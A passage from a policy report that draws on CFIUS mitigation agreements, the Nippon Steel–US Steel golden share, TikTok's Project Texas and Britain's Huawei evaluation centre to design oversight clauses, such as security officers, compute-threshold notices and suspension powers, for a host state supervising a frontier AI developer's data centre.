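Once a company has signed a mitigation agreement, officials need a way to see what it is doing and to step in before it makes a change they would regret. They can place people they trust inside the company and reserve certain decisions for the government. The measures CFIUS adopted in 2025 did both, and included government-approved security officers, directors and board observers, corporate security committees, proxy agreements, voting trusts, limits on who may hold certain jobs, and a duty to ask before moving data.

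### Security officers, directors and observers

A security officer is an employee who applies the agreement from day to day. The officer typically keeps the list of people who may enter a restricted room, trains new staff and reports breaches. The company proposes a candidate, and the government can reject them. Some of the 2025 measures required a security officer, an outside monitor or a government official to approve visits by foreign nationals in advance. The officer has real power over physical access and user accounts but very little over strategy. The company pays the officer's salary, which may be why some agreements require it to prevent or disclose conflicts of interest.

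A security director sits on the board, with a vote and access to its papers. One vote among eight or ten seldom decides anything, so the director is mostly useful to the government as a source of early warning. At foreign-owned companies that do classified work, the foreign parent nominates the outside directors, the responsible agency must approve them, and a past financial tie rules a candidate out, according to a podcast by the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). One of the lawyers on the podcast said that such directors "wear two hats", since they serve the company and also protect national security.

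A board observer attends meetings and reads board papers but can't vote. Observers normally don't owe the company the legal duties that directors do, so they can work openly for the government. A corporate security committee, made up of approved directors and security-cleared managers, handles sensitive matters without the owner's own directors present.

Limits on who can hold certain jobs are simpler. For example, an agreement may reserve the chief executive's job for a citizen or keep the foreign owner's staff off the team that runs the network.

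### Taking the foreign owner out of decisions

The CFIUS report mentions proxy agreements and voting trusts without explaining them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon body that clears companies for classified work, gives a clearer picture in its published templates for companies with foreign owners. CFIUS mitigation is legally separate, but its instruments share names and methods with DCSA's. This table draws on DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* and on slides from the defence trade association NDIA.

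| Foreign owner's position | Instrument | Who sits on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Holds shares but can't elect a director | Board resolution | Nobody from the owner |
| Minority stake with a right to a seat | Security control agreement | The owner's director, balanced by an approved outside director |
| Owns or effectively controls the company | Special security agreement | Approved outside directors, who outnumber the owner's |
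| Owns or effectively controls the company | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Approved proxy holders or trustees, and nobody from the owner |

Suppose a British company owns an American maker of military radios. Under a proxy agreement, the British company hands its voting rights to three American citizens whom DCSA has approved and who have no previous connection with either company. They run the radio maker as if they owned it, and need the British owner's consent for only five things: selling all or a substantial part of its assets, pledging its stock, merging or reorganising it, dissolving it, and filing for bankruptcy. A voting trust is almost identical, but the trustees also take legal title to the stock. The owner's staff can't make routine business visits to the radio maker, which needs a plan to control emails and calls with them.

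In return, the radio maker can compete for the most secret contracts. Under a special security agreement, the British owner would keep its seats on the board, but before giving the company top secret information, the government might have to determine that doing so wouldn't harm national security. An owner can therefore choose how much control to give up based on the work it wants. DCSA also requires a company under a proxy agreement or voting trust to be able to survive as a business without its owner.

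### Prior non-objection in practice

The 2025 CFIUS measures gave the government more control over some decisions than others. A company only had to notify and consult officials before some business decisions. Moving data required prior non-objection, and any increase in the foreign buyer's ownership or rights required approval.

The difference between non-objection and approval matters when the agency falls behind. A backlog lets risky changes through under a non-objection rule that treats 30 days of silence as consent, but it can halt a company's business if the company must wait for written approval. A host state with a small office would have to choose which of these risks to accept. The pause in CFIUS cases during the 2025 funding gaps suggests that even a well-established system can keep companies waiting a long time.

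### How Nippon Steel got US Steel

The broadest set of these rights in recent years applies to a company from an ally, Japan's Nippon Steel, which accepted them in June 2025 in exchange for permission to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion. The terms were highly unusual, although screening companies from allied countries is routine. If each deal is counted only once, investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada brought the most cases to CFIUS in 2025.

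The companies published a summary of the agreement but not the full text. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) lists its main terms. Nippon must invest about $11 billion in US Steel by 2028. US Steel must keep its headquarters in Pittsburgh, and American citizens must hold a majority of its board seats and its key management posts, including chief executive. Three independent directors form a Government Security Committee, which supervises compliance and reports to the board and the government.

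US Steel also issued a golden share to the government. A golden share is a special share that gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, and governments have often kept one when privatising a strategic company. This one pays no dividend and carries no ordinary votes. It lets the government appoint and remove one director, and US Steel needs consent to:

- cut the investment Nippon promised
- change its name, move its headquarters or reincorporate abroad
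- transfer production or jobs out of the United States
- make material acquisitions of competing American businesses
- take certain decisions on closing or idling plants, trade, labour and foreign sourcing.

The company's charter requires "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president. At any other time, consent must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. *US Steel buyout gives Trump a new power* (Butler, 2025) reports the White House's reply that the share belongs to whoever is president, but that is hard to reconcile with the charter's wording. According to The Daily Upside's *US Flexes Golden Share in Nippon Merger with US Steel*, Nippon wanted the powers to end after three or four years, but American officials insisted that they be permanent.

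In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), dated 20 November, Trump later delegated the consent rights to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce. He also appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, to the board. The companies had described this seat as one for an independent director, but Shapiro works for the government, though he may well be independent of Nippon.

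### The veto at Granite City

David Plotinsky, a lawyer quoted by S&P Global when the deal closed, expected the golden share to "just be the hook to get the director". Its first known use involved the veto. In September 2025 US Steel told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would stop in November, but that it would keep paying them. Under the agreement, Nippon needed Trump's approval to close the plant within two years, according to *Granite City Works must remain open* (Ritenbaugh 2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called US Steel's chief executive and said that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days, according to *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli 2025).

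The threat worked quickly because the decision was simple and local: US Steel ran the plant, anyone could tell whether it was making steel, and the company could not move the furnaces to Japan. The case also shows how broadly officials can interpret a security agreement. Domestic steel capacity has some military value, but saving 800 jobs before an election year would also have appealed to any politician.

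In *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*, Bauerle Danzman (2025) answers no, because the government took no economic stake and won't run the company day to day. She still considers US Steel to be under government control. She doubts that officials could make Nippon keep investing if the steel market collapsed, and she is right, because a veto can forbid a spending cut but can't supply the money. She also warns that golden shares make a company less valuable to other investors, so using them widely would make the United States a less attractive place to invest.

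Friedman and colleagues see a conflict with Trump's own investment policy, which tells CFIUS to stop using complex and open-ended agreements. The steelworkers' union said it still lacked information about key parts of the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* (2025). Political criticism has continued. In *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, Noah (2026) says the golden share puts Trump in a difficult position, and begins with a resolution denouncing socialism that the Republican-controlled House had just passed.

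In his letter, Trump defends the share as a way to keep American plants running, which he says national security depends on. A June 2026 article in the Washington Examiner, *Howard Lutnick on the anniversary of the deal that saved U.S. Steel*, was headlined "Promises kept". *Japan Attempts to Revive an American Industrial Icon* (Davis, 2026) gives some support for that claim. It describes Nippon's engineers upgrading a Pennsylvania mill that had seemed close to closing, and workers clearing land for a new rolling mill. But this is better evidence that the bargaining worked than that the veto did, because Nippon raised its investment promises while it still feared losing the deal, and it has its own commercial reasons to modernise the mills.

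### Where the subsidiary's authority ends

The golden share is in US Steel, so, as Bauerle Danzman points out, it gives the US government no formal say over the rest of Nippon's business. This limit hardly mattered, because US Steel owned the plants the government cared about and had its own management in Pittsburgh.

The American developer's subsidiary in the host state would control much less. Its board could decide on hiring, access to the leased halls, local contractors and security spending, while headquarters would decide what to train, which safeguards to build in and when to release the model. A golden share in the subsidiary could therefore stop the developer from selling or closing its local operation, but not from releasing a dangerous model trained there.

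The host could instead ask for a golden share in the American parent, like the one the US government took in US Steel, but CFIUS would probably review the deal. The CFIUS definition of control, in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, covers the power to decide important matters "whether or not exercised", and lists "a special share" as one way to hold that power. Deals that involve control by a foreign government normally go to a full investigation, so a middle power might need US permission to obtain the share.

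Under a proxy agreement, three trusted citizens of the host state could run a data centre building, since the skills and contracts they need are mostly local. They couldn't run a frontier AI developer's subsidiary independently, because without a right to the model weights and a supply of new models, it would have nothing of its own to run on its 150,000 leased chips. The subsidiary would therefore fail DCSA's test of whether a company can survive without its owner. TikTok's planned separate American board faced a milder version of this dependence. The hyperscaler's local company is a better candidate, although it too would need software and spare parts from its parent.

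### Three clauses for the 300-megawatt site

The host government could give up on governing the parent company and ask only for a locally cleared security officer, a board observer at the developer's subsidiary, and notice before a much larger training run.

The security officer would learn who enters the halls, who has administrator accounts, which drives leave the building and who has tried to break the rules. In DCSA's scheme, outside directors must ensure that the agency is told of known attempts to violate the agreement, and the host could give its officer the same duty. The officer could turn away a visitor, suspend a local technician's account or hold back a crate of discarded drives. With two companies on the site, the host would need an officer at each company or a single officer whose authority both accept.

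Remote access is the weak point, because an engineer at headquarters could copy the weights over the network without going through the security officer at the site. The host could require the officer's approval for any large transfer of weights out of the site and enforce this with a technical lock. The developer would then worry that the officer might steal the weights for the host. Requiring both the officer's approval and the developer's key to open the lock would ease much of that worry, because the officer could block a transfer but not make one alone. These controls would not show whether the model can help somebody build a weapon.

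A board observer would see the subsidiary's budget, lease, hiring plans and any incident reports that reach the board. A plan to double the leased space, for example, would give the host months of warning. But if the subsidiary's board meets four times a year to approve accounts, the observer may never hear about a training run, let alone its test results. Evaluators working inside the developer itself would see far more. The host could learn more from the observer by requiring the developer to put planned runs and serious incidents on the subsidiary's agenda, with papers from headquarters, and by letting the observer report them to the government, though the observer would still have no power to stop anything.

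Notice before a much larger training run comes closest to the decisions the host cares about, but the agreement has to define "much larger" with a number. Developers measure training compute in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the whole site performs about 1.3 × 10^25 a day. Suppose the developer told the host on arrival that its largest run would use 10^26 operations, about eight days of the site's full capacity. The agreement might then require notice before any run of 10^27 operations or more, which would take about eleven weeks at full capacity.

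A developer could avoid that threshold by doing 6 × 10^26 operations in the host state and the same amount in Texas, or by training in stages and calling each stage a separate run. The clause should count all the compute that goes into a model, including compute used at other sites and to train any earlier model whose weights it starts from. Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. A second trigger based on dangerous-capability tests would catch some of those cases.

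The host would learn from a notice how large the run is, when it will happen, what the developer expects the model to be able to do, and which tests it plans along the way. If the developer only had to notify officials, they could only ask questions and perhaps prepare. If the run required their prior non-objection, they could keep it off the site or insist on tests at agreed checkpoints. A 30-day wait needn't be ruinous if the developer gives notice early and uses the chips for other work in the meantime. If all the chips sat idle, the wait would cost about $75 million at the earlier estimate of $2.5 million a day.

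Even then, the developer could respond to an objection by training the model in another country, where the host could no longer monitor the run. The host could still require the developer to obtain its non-objection before loading a new model onto the site's chips to serve customers. This requirement would cover models trained anywhere, and the security officer could check which weights arrive. However, customers in the host state might still reach the model through a data centre abroad.

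## Separating local operations under an outside overseer: TikTok's Project Texas

TikTok offered the US government a more drastic safeguard than a security officer or board observer, who works inside a company that its foreign owner still runs. It proposed to move its sensitive American work into a separate subsidiary and pay Oracle, another American company, to watch what passed between that subsidiary and the rest of the business. Officials turned the offer down, but TikTok built much of it anyway, and the joint venture that now runs the American app grew out of it.

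CFIUS sent ByteDance its first questions in 2019, two years after ByteDance bought Musical.ly, TikTok's predecessor in the United States. In July 2020 the committee told ByteDance that it had found no mitigation terms that would work, and two weeks later President Trump ordered a sale. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court put the case on hold at both sides' request so that they could negotiate. TikTok submitted its last draft agreement on 23 August 2022, but nobody signed it. The Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix*, a file of documents from TikTok's later lawsuit, includes a redacted copy.

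### The subsidiary and its board

TikTok set up a subsidiary, TikTok US Data Security (USDS), in July 2022. According to Perault and Sacks, USDS would take over every team that handled American users' data, worked with the app's code or moderated videos, and would have its own human resources department. Marketing and public policy could stay outside USDS because they didn't need the data. All USDS employees would have to be American citizens or green card holders. The government would hear about each candidate and could run extra background checks or refuse the appointment.

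TikTok would nominate the directors of USDS, and CFIUS would vet them. The board would report to CFIUS and not to ByteDance. Under the draft, its security directors could have no job or financial tie with ByteDance. They would owe their legal duties only to USDS and to the monitoring agencies, the government bodies that would check compliance with the agreement. If the interests of USDS and national security conflicted, national security would come first, and the agencies would decide what it required. The outside directors of defence contractors also "wear two hats", but this clause set the priority between the two roles in advance. The agencies could also have a director removed within two days for seriously neglecting these duties.

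### What could leave the country

Oracle's cloud would host the American app, and all American traffic would pass through it. Blocking all data transfers abroad would have cut Americans off from TikTok users elsewhere, so the draft sorted data into three classes. Protected data, such as passwords and private content, had to stay with USDS except under narrow access rules. ByteDance could receive public data, including any video a user published. It could also receive "excepted" data, which covered certain agreed fields, information users had agreed to share, and encrypted phone numbers and email addresses.

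Perault and Sacks give everyday examples of data that would have to cross the boundary. A viewer in another country might like an American's video, or an American might message a friend abroad. If someone deleted a video that people overseas had already watched, TikTok would have to pass on the deletion. Oracle would monitor these flows with automated checks and human spot checks. TikTok said CFIUS had vetted all of the flows.

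### Code review and Oracle's signature

ByteDance would continue to write the software, partly in China. The draft set out how a new version would reach American users:

1. ByteDance copies the source code into a "transparency centre", a secure site for inspection, with an inventory of its components.
2. Oracle's engineers look for malicious code and security flaws, and a separate inspector can look too.
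3. USDS and Oracle, and nobody else, turn the source code into working software.
4. Oracle digitally signs the inventory, and USDS can't release software without that signature.

If Oracle found malicious code, it had to tell CFIUS within one business day, and before it told ByteDance.

The draft allowed some software to run before Oracle had finished inspecting it, although TikTok's briefing gave the impression that Oracle would inspect everything first. Oracle had to finish inspecting a change to the phone app before users received it, but it could finish inspecting a change to server software, including the recommendation algorithm, up to 30 days after the change went live. A signature on server software therefore showed where the software came from, but not necessarily that anyone had finished inspecting it. AI models also run on servers, so a host that copied this clause might not get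 its test results until a month after the model's public release.

Another clause would do even more damage in an AI agreement. Oracle was to check whether the recommendation algorithm matched its documentation, but a finding against the algorithm could not rest "solely on outcome-based evidence". The reason given in the draft was that machine learning can produce varied results without any breach of the rules. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid blaming TikTok whenever an awkward video becomes popular. With an AI model, however, outcomes are most of the evidence an inspector has, and they are all that the dosing test measures.

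### The six overseers

TikTok planned for six overseers besides CFIUS. *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?* (Perault 2024) describes how far the company had got with each by May 2024, relying on TikTok's own account.

| Overseer | Task | Status in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Host the app, monitor data flows, review code | Working |
| Source code inspector | Review the code independently of Oracle | Three firms planned |
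| Data deletion auditor | Confirm that TikTok had erased old American data from its own servers | Chosen, audit unfinished |
| Cybersecurity auditor | Audit the American platform once | Initial assessment finished |
| Third-party monitor | Check continuously that the company kept the agreement | Not in place |
| Third-party auditor | Audit compliance yearly if CFIUS asked | Not in place |

The third-party monitor would have had the most independence. USDS would pay the monitor, but the monitor would owe its legal duty to the government. It would attend every USDS board meeting and report any suspected violation within a day. The company couldn't dismiss the monitor without the agencies' consent, and it couldn't see the monitor's annual report to the agencies.

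Officials could also inspect U.S. premises themselves, including contractors' premises, with one day's notice, or none in an emergency. They could therefore have visited Oracle's server halls, but not the offices in China where ByteDance's engineers wrote code.

### Two ways to switch off TikTok

TikTok called the last part of its offer a "kill switch". The draft listed twelve events after which the company would have to cut off American users within three days. These included denying Oracle access to the code, releasing software outside the inspection process, deliberately keeping data it had promised to delete, and underfunding Oracle's work. Only the agencies could let the service restart. If the company didn't comply, they could order Oracle to suspend the app. The shutdown would not affect users in other countries.

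Oracle also had a separate power to suspend the app over disputed code. If ByteDance refused a change needed to comply with the agreement, or failed to answer within three days, Oracle had to look for another solution. If it found none, it would give two to four days' notice and then suspend the app. ByteDance could ask the agencies for a waiver, and a majority of the security directors could overrule Oracle if they gave written reasons. Even if everyone met these deadlines, suspending the app could take a week.

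Officials' judgment that the app was dangerous was not, alone, one of the twelve events. The government complained in court that the draft gave it nothing like "complete discretion" to shut TikTok down. TikTok replied that no CFIUS agreement had ever included a unilateral remedy this large, and both statements could well be true.

### Why officials rejected the plan

The federal appeals court ruling in Washington sets out the government's reasons. The most basic was that some American data would still reach China and ByteDance's executives could still direct the American business. Officials also lacked the visibility and resources to check compliance. They predicted that USDS staff would give in to ByteDance's demands even if the staff knew the Chinese government was behind those demands.

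After long technical discussions with Oracle, they also doubted that it could review the code adequately. They argued that China could exert influence through the app's commercial features, and that even a check of every line of code wouldn't reveal it.

TikTok answered that it would anonymise data, that Oracle could speed up its review with standard industry methods, and that the recommendation algorithm was already in Oracle's cloud. The court treated these as disagreements of judgement and deferred to the government on national security. It didn't find that Project Texas would have failed, but it noted that, according to TikTok's own witnesses, ByteDance would remain "completely in control" of developing the source code. This seems the strongest point against the plan, because Oracle could reject ByteDance's code but had no right to write a replacement.

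Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, was blunter, saying that people who still believed in mitigation had overlooked TikTok's "long track record of deceit". A House resolution on the bill cited press reports that ByteDance employees had used TikTok data to monitor the locations of particular Americans. The House committee's report on the bill shows that Congress wanted a complete break. After a sale, the American app could have no "operational relationship" with ByteDance, and the report specifically ruled out cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data, both of which Project Texas would have supervised.

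In *What Happened to TikTok's Project Texas?*, Perault (2024) complains that lawmakers never seriously considered stronger terms. He suggests they could have demanded more auditors or a version of TikTok that kept Americans apart from everyone else. (The university centre he directed had received TikTok funding.) He is probably right that lawmakers gave these options too little thought. But more auditors wouldn't have changed who wrote the code, and a separate American version would have lost much of what people use TikTok for.

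The appeals court also objected to the plan because it thought that involving the government in the daily running of a major communications platform would raise free speech problems of its own, which a sale would avoid. A host that wanted the power to suspend a chatbot used by millions might face the same argument in its own courts.

### What TikTok built without an agreement

TikTok went ahead with parts of the plan on its own. Perault reports that by May 2024 every American user was on a version of the app that ran in Oracle's cloud, and USDS staff released all updates. USDS had grown from about 700 employees to more than 2,000 in roughly sixteen months. Oracle could stop all data flows, which would make the app useless in the United States.

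Some gaps were TikTok's responsibility. It hadn't deleted all the old American data from foreign servers, and a protective software layer that Oracle was supposed to build around the app was unfinished. Others existed because the government wasn't taking part. USDS had no independent board because officials hadn't approved TikTok's nominees, and Oracle had no agreed channel for reporting risks to the government.

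An AI developer could likewise separate its local staff and hire auditors without being asked. Announcing this publicly might bind it to some extent, since American consumer protection law, as Perault notes, lets regulators act against companies that break public promises. But no one in the host government would be responsible for responding if the auditors found something alarming.

There is little evidence on whether the full design works. The US government rejected it before anyone could try it, largely because it didn't trust ByteDance. A host that trusts an American developer more than the US trusted ByteDance might reasonably accept a similar plan.

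### The 2024 law and the joint venture

The law that President Biden signed in April 2024 put pressure on TikTok through its suppliers. Unless ByteDance sold TikTok, app stores could no longer distribute the app and hosting companies could no longer support it. The House report describes fines of up to $5,000 for each American user, a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for about 170 million users. Oracle, the overseer, was therefore also one of the companies that could be fined. A host country could use the same method for AI, because a hyperscaler with buildings in the country is easier to fine than a developer overseas. The appeals court upheld the law in December 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

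Under this law, a Chinese stake of 20 per cent or more counts as control by a foreign adversary, which is presumably why ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the joint venture formed in January 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX hold 15 per cent each. According to TechInformed, the new investors together own half of the venture, and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own 30.1 per cent. ByteDance remains the largest single shareholder (Trivium China, 2026).

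Silver Lake's press release announcing the joint venture describes the division of work. The venture protects American data, decides what content to remove and reviews the source code with Oracle's help. It will also retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on American data in Oracle's cloud. TikTok's global business still runs U.S. e-commerce, advertising and marketing. Officials had feared Chinese influence through commercial features like these.

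Critics doubt that ByteDance has really left. FDD (2026), a think tank that had supported the 2024 law in court, observes that TikTok's chief executive and ByteDance representatives are among the venture's leaders. It adds that TikTok was already retraining the algorithm on American data before the deal. Trivium China found the announcement unclear about who owns the algorithm, but TikTok's chief executive wrote in a December memo that ByteDance would keep the rights and license them for a fee. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that the fee might reach half of the venture's American profits.

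A continuing licence is hard to reconcile with a law that bans "any cooperation" on operating the algorithm. However, Congress left the President to decide whether a sale qualified, and Trump had already approved the framework by executive order in September 2025. The venture's defenders could also argue that it has merely licensed software, which American staff now retrain and run. That argument works if the venture can maintain the algorithm without ByteDance's engineers, but it is unclear from the press release whether it can.

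In the venture's first days, users accused it of suppressing criticism of Trump, and California's governor ordered an investigation. The venture blamed a power failure at a data centre. When a government helps choose who controls a platform, some users will suspect the new owners of serving that government. A host that arranged local control of an AI service should expect similar suspicion.

### Oracle as overseer and investor

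The 2022 draft would have kept Oracle an arm's-length supplier by barring TikTok and ByteDance from giving it shares or any right to take part in running their companies. Oracle now, however, owns part of the joint venture, has an executive on its seven-member board, and sells the venture its hosting. It is also the "Trusted Security Partner" that helps review the code.

If Oracle reports a serious flaw, it may reduce the value of its stake in the venture and lose revenue from a large customer. Oracle would not necessarily hide a flaw, because a scandal could cost it far more than the stake is worth. The venture has also promised that outside experts will audit and certify its security programme. Even so, the 2022 arrangement was better, because Oracle's only conflict of interest was its fees from TikTok, and the arrangement partly dealt with that by forbidding TikTok to dismiss Oracle without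 the government's consent.

### A cloud company watching its AI tenant

The hyperscaler is the obvious candidate for Oracle's role at the 300-megawatt data centre. It already controls the doors, the power and the network. It could record every large data transfer out of the site and cut off a tenant that broke the rules.

A hyperscaler overseeing an AI developer that rents its compute would often have worse conflicts of interest than Oracle's. It earns revenue from the developer and may also own part of it, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Some hyperscalers also build competing models. An investor has a reason to overlook problems at the developer, and a competitor has a reason to pry into its secrets. Google could have both reasons if it oversaw Anthropic.

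The TikTok draft agreement addresses the fear of copying well. The source code could not leave the transparency centre, and ByteDance could restrict Oracle's use of it to the purposes of the agreement. ByteDance could also monitor the centre to protect its secrets, provided it didn't interfere with the inspection. An AI developer would want at least as much protection before it let a rival's engineers see its training code.

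The draft offers less help with an overseer that is too lenient. CFIUS could have ordered TikTok to replace Oracle, but a host can't easily replace a hyperscaler that owns the building. The host would do better to divide the work between the hyperscaler and an independent inspector. The hyperscaler would handle tasks that only the building's owner can do, such as keeping entry records, measuring network traffic and carrying out a suspension. The inspector would decide whether the developer had broken the agreement. The draft required TikTok to put the source code inspector's fees in escrow each year, to be held by a neutral party. The host could pay its inspector the same way and have the hyperscaler's records sent directly to officials.

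This division would also suit each party's skills. A cloud company knows how to run servers, but judging an AI model is a different job from reading source code, which Oracle and Britain's HCSEC already found hard.

### What a separate local operation would cost

TikTok estimated that USDS would cost $1.5 billion to set up and between $700 million and $1 billion a year to run. By May 2024 it said it had spent more than $2 billion on Project Texas. As the company grew, it would often have to hire two people for the same job, one in USDS and one in the global business. It also expected the app to run less smoothly, because some data would have to travel further. The American algorithm would lose much of TikTok's foreign training data.

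The annual cost is about the same as the $900 million that the chips at the 300-megawatt site lose in value each year under the earlier assumptions. TikTok could spread it over 170 million American users, at roughly $4 to $6 each. For an AI developer with 10 million users in the host state, the same bill would come to $70 to $100 each. The bill would be somewhat smaller in a smaller country, which would need fewer support staff and moderators, but reviewing software costs the same however many people use it. Several host states could reduce the burden by sharing one subsidiary and one set of inspectors.

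A local subsidiary could plausibly run most of the inference at the site. It could hold customers' records, respond to incidents, and control which models go onto the chips. The developer would still supply the models, much as ByteDance supplied the code, but local staff could refuse to install a new one until the inspector had tested it.

Training would be far harder to separate. The researchers who design a run and fix its problems mostly work at headquarters, and they need constant access to the chips. Duplicating that staff locally would mean building a second frontier AI developer. Retraining a finished model locally, as the TikTok venture does with its algorithm, wouldn't solve this either. TikTok's algorithm can learn what Americans like to watch from American data, but after a little extra training on local data, most of a frontier model's abilities would still come from headquarters'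 original training.

### Suspending an AI system

Oracle might have needed a week to suspend TikTok, mostly to give ByteDance time to respond and to let people debate whether a suspension was justified. A host that copied this procedure for an AI model would have to leave the model running in the meantime.

To act sooner, the host would need a legal right to order an immediate stop, and a hyperscaler that could carry out the order if the developer didn't. The host should test this arrangement regularly to find any faults before an emergency.

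It is harder to decide when the host may use the switch. A fixed list of events, like the twelve in the TikTok draft, protects the company from arbitrary decisions but prevents officials from responding to a danger that isn't on the list. Complete discretion would let them respond, but few developers would accept one official being able to stop a training run of several months at will.

A compromise would let the host stop a single run or model for up to 72 hours on its own judgement. To extend the stop, the host would have to show that one of the listed events had occurred. Under the earlier assumptions, halting all the chips for 72 hours would cost about $7.5 million, which the host could agree to pay if it found nothing wrong. A training run could resume from its last checkpoint after the stop. But a hospital that relies on a stopped model can't wait three days, so the developer should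 keep an older, tested model ready to take over.

The TikTok draft also addressed what would happen if ByteDance's home government prevented it from complying. The draft required ByteDance to obtain any permission it needed from the Chinese authorities and did not accept their refusal as an excuse. If a refusal stopped ByteDance from meeting its obligations, it had to suspend the American app. Similarly, if a developer's government forbids it to share test results, a host could require the developer to take the untested model off the local chips. That would be harsh on a developer that wanted to cooperate, but otherwise the host would have to keep running a model it could no longer check.

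## Inspecting the product: the Huawei evaluation centre

The public never learned how good Oracle was at finding flaws in TikTok's code, but Britain published years of results from a similar inspection. At HCSEC, the Huawei evaluation centre that opened in Banbury in 2010, engineers read Huawei's source code and tested its equipment. They found hundreds of flaws and reported them to the government and the telecoms operators. By 2020 Huawei was fixing the flaws they reported, but it kept writing software with new ones.

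### Who owned it, paid for it and directed it

Huawei owned and funded HCSEC. Oliver Dowden, then the digital secretary, was asked whether Huawei would keep funding it and replied that "Huawei has always paid for it in the past", according to Verdict. But the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed the work. All staff needed Developed Vetting, the highest British security clearance, which is also required for members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until their clearance came through, typically after six months. In 2017 three recruits failed the vetting and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*.

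The UK government also reviewed whether GCHQ should run the centre, and decided against it. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated a takeover, and taxpayers might have become liable if GCHQ had placed itself between Huawei and its British customers. The review instead recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff. Until then, GCHQ could only veto candidates through vetting. A host government that wanted its own staff to inspect an AI data centre would probably face similar agreements between the hyperscaler and its suppliers.

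In 2014 the government added an Oversight Board. GCHQ chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members included more Huawei managers, HCSEC's managing director, civil servants, and security chiefs from the operators BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement. Every year the board advised the National Security Adviser on whether HCSEC was independent, competent and effective.

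Huawei had a seat on the board that oversaw its inspectors. This seems odd, but it made the board's criticism hard for Huawei to dismiss as American propaganda, because the members, including Huawei's own executives, unanimously approved the reports published from 2018 to 2021.

### Keeping the inspectors independent

Huawei paid HCSEC's inspectors, which gave them a reason to be lenient. To guard against this, the Oversight Board commissioned an annual audit from Ernst & Young, at the government's expense. Vetted auditors checked whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with HCSEC's budget, hiring, purchasing, planning or reports. They didn't assess the engineers' technical skill, which the NCSC reviewed separately, or check who could get into the building and its computers, so a clean audit showed little more than that Huawei wasn't pressuring HCSEC's managers.

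The audits found no major problem. Huawei doesn't seem to have underfunded the centre either. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) records that Huawei had approved a budget for better premises, and that the centre's total budget rose by 60 per cent in 2018, partly to pay for the move.

The auditors repeatedly found late deliveries. Huawei had 12 weeks to supply hardware that HCSEC requested and 30 days to supply source code. In 2020 it missed the deadline for six of nine hardware requests, though the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that this had done no harm. A year earlier, however, a late software delivery had held up a review (HCSEC Oversight Board, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, 2020).

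Another finding was that Huawei was late in renewing the "letter of authority" that let HCSEC's managing director hire staff and spend money. Only Huawei's letter gave the director those powers, and it expired on 20 December 2020. HCSEC kept working and Huawei corrected the lapse, so the practical effect was small. Still, the company under inspection could have weakened its inspectors by not renewing the letter.

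A more serious dispute in the same year, 2020, concerned who chose the products HCSEC examined. The NCSC had always maintained that it alone could decide, but "a contractual matter" limited its choice in practice. The HCSEC Oversight Board linked the matter to uncertainty about a telecoms security bill then before Parliament, but didn't say what the contract was or which products it affected. The Board stated its objection four times in one report and added that Huawei "understands" its position, which doesn't necessarily mean Huawei accepted it.

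If the developer at the 300-megawatt site pays for its own inspectors, the host can avoid both problems fairly easily. It can require several years' funding in advance, so that the inspectors' authority never depends on an annual letter. It can also put the right to choose what they examine into the operating permit, where a commercial contract can't override it.

### How an evaluation worked

British operators, HCSEC and the NCSC jointly agreed each year's evaluation programme, ranking Huawei products, such as the base stations that connect phones to a mobile network, by risk. Planning jointly kept any one operator from pushing its own purchases to the front of the queue. A technical director at the NCSC then signed off the programme. The NCSC wanted HCSEC to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and on average HCSEC did.

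Next, HCSEC would ask Huawei for the base station and its source code. In a product evaluation, engineers examined the base station in isolation. In a solution evaluation, they examined an operator's whole set-up, using copies of customers' networks that they had built in Banbury. There was far too much code for people to read line by line, so HCSEC developed software tools to scan all of it.

When the engineers found a flaw, they assessed how serious it was and reported it to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could hold back the full details from Huawei while the operators protected their networks. They did this in 2019, so a laboratory that Huawei owned was keeping secrets from Huawei on the British government's behalf. (The system wasn't perfect. In the same year the auditors found three cases in which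 Huawei had received reports first, all about minor issues.)

Huawei then wrote a fix, and HCSEC sometimes checked whether it worked. The operator decided whether to use the equipment, because the Oversight Board had no say over purchases. One operator installed a Huawei system for handling text messages even though HCSEC's evaluation had run into problems. The operator expected to upgrade to a version that HCSEC could evaluate, but had not done so by the time of the 2018 report.

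Huawei's habit of tailoring its software slowed all this down. In 2019 HCSEC had to analyse five different versions of the same 5G base station for four operators. Huawei said they all belonged to one global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so it couldn't rely on other countries' inspections.

### Binary equivalence

A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file of instructions that a machine runs. HCSEC read the source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. Huawei could have shown the inspectors clean source code and, on purpose or by accident, shipped a binary made from different code.

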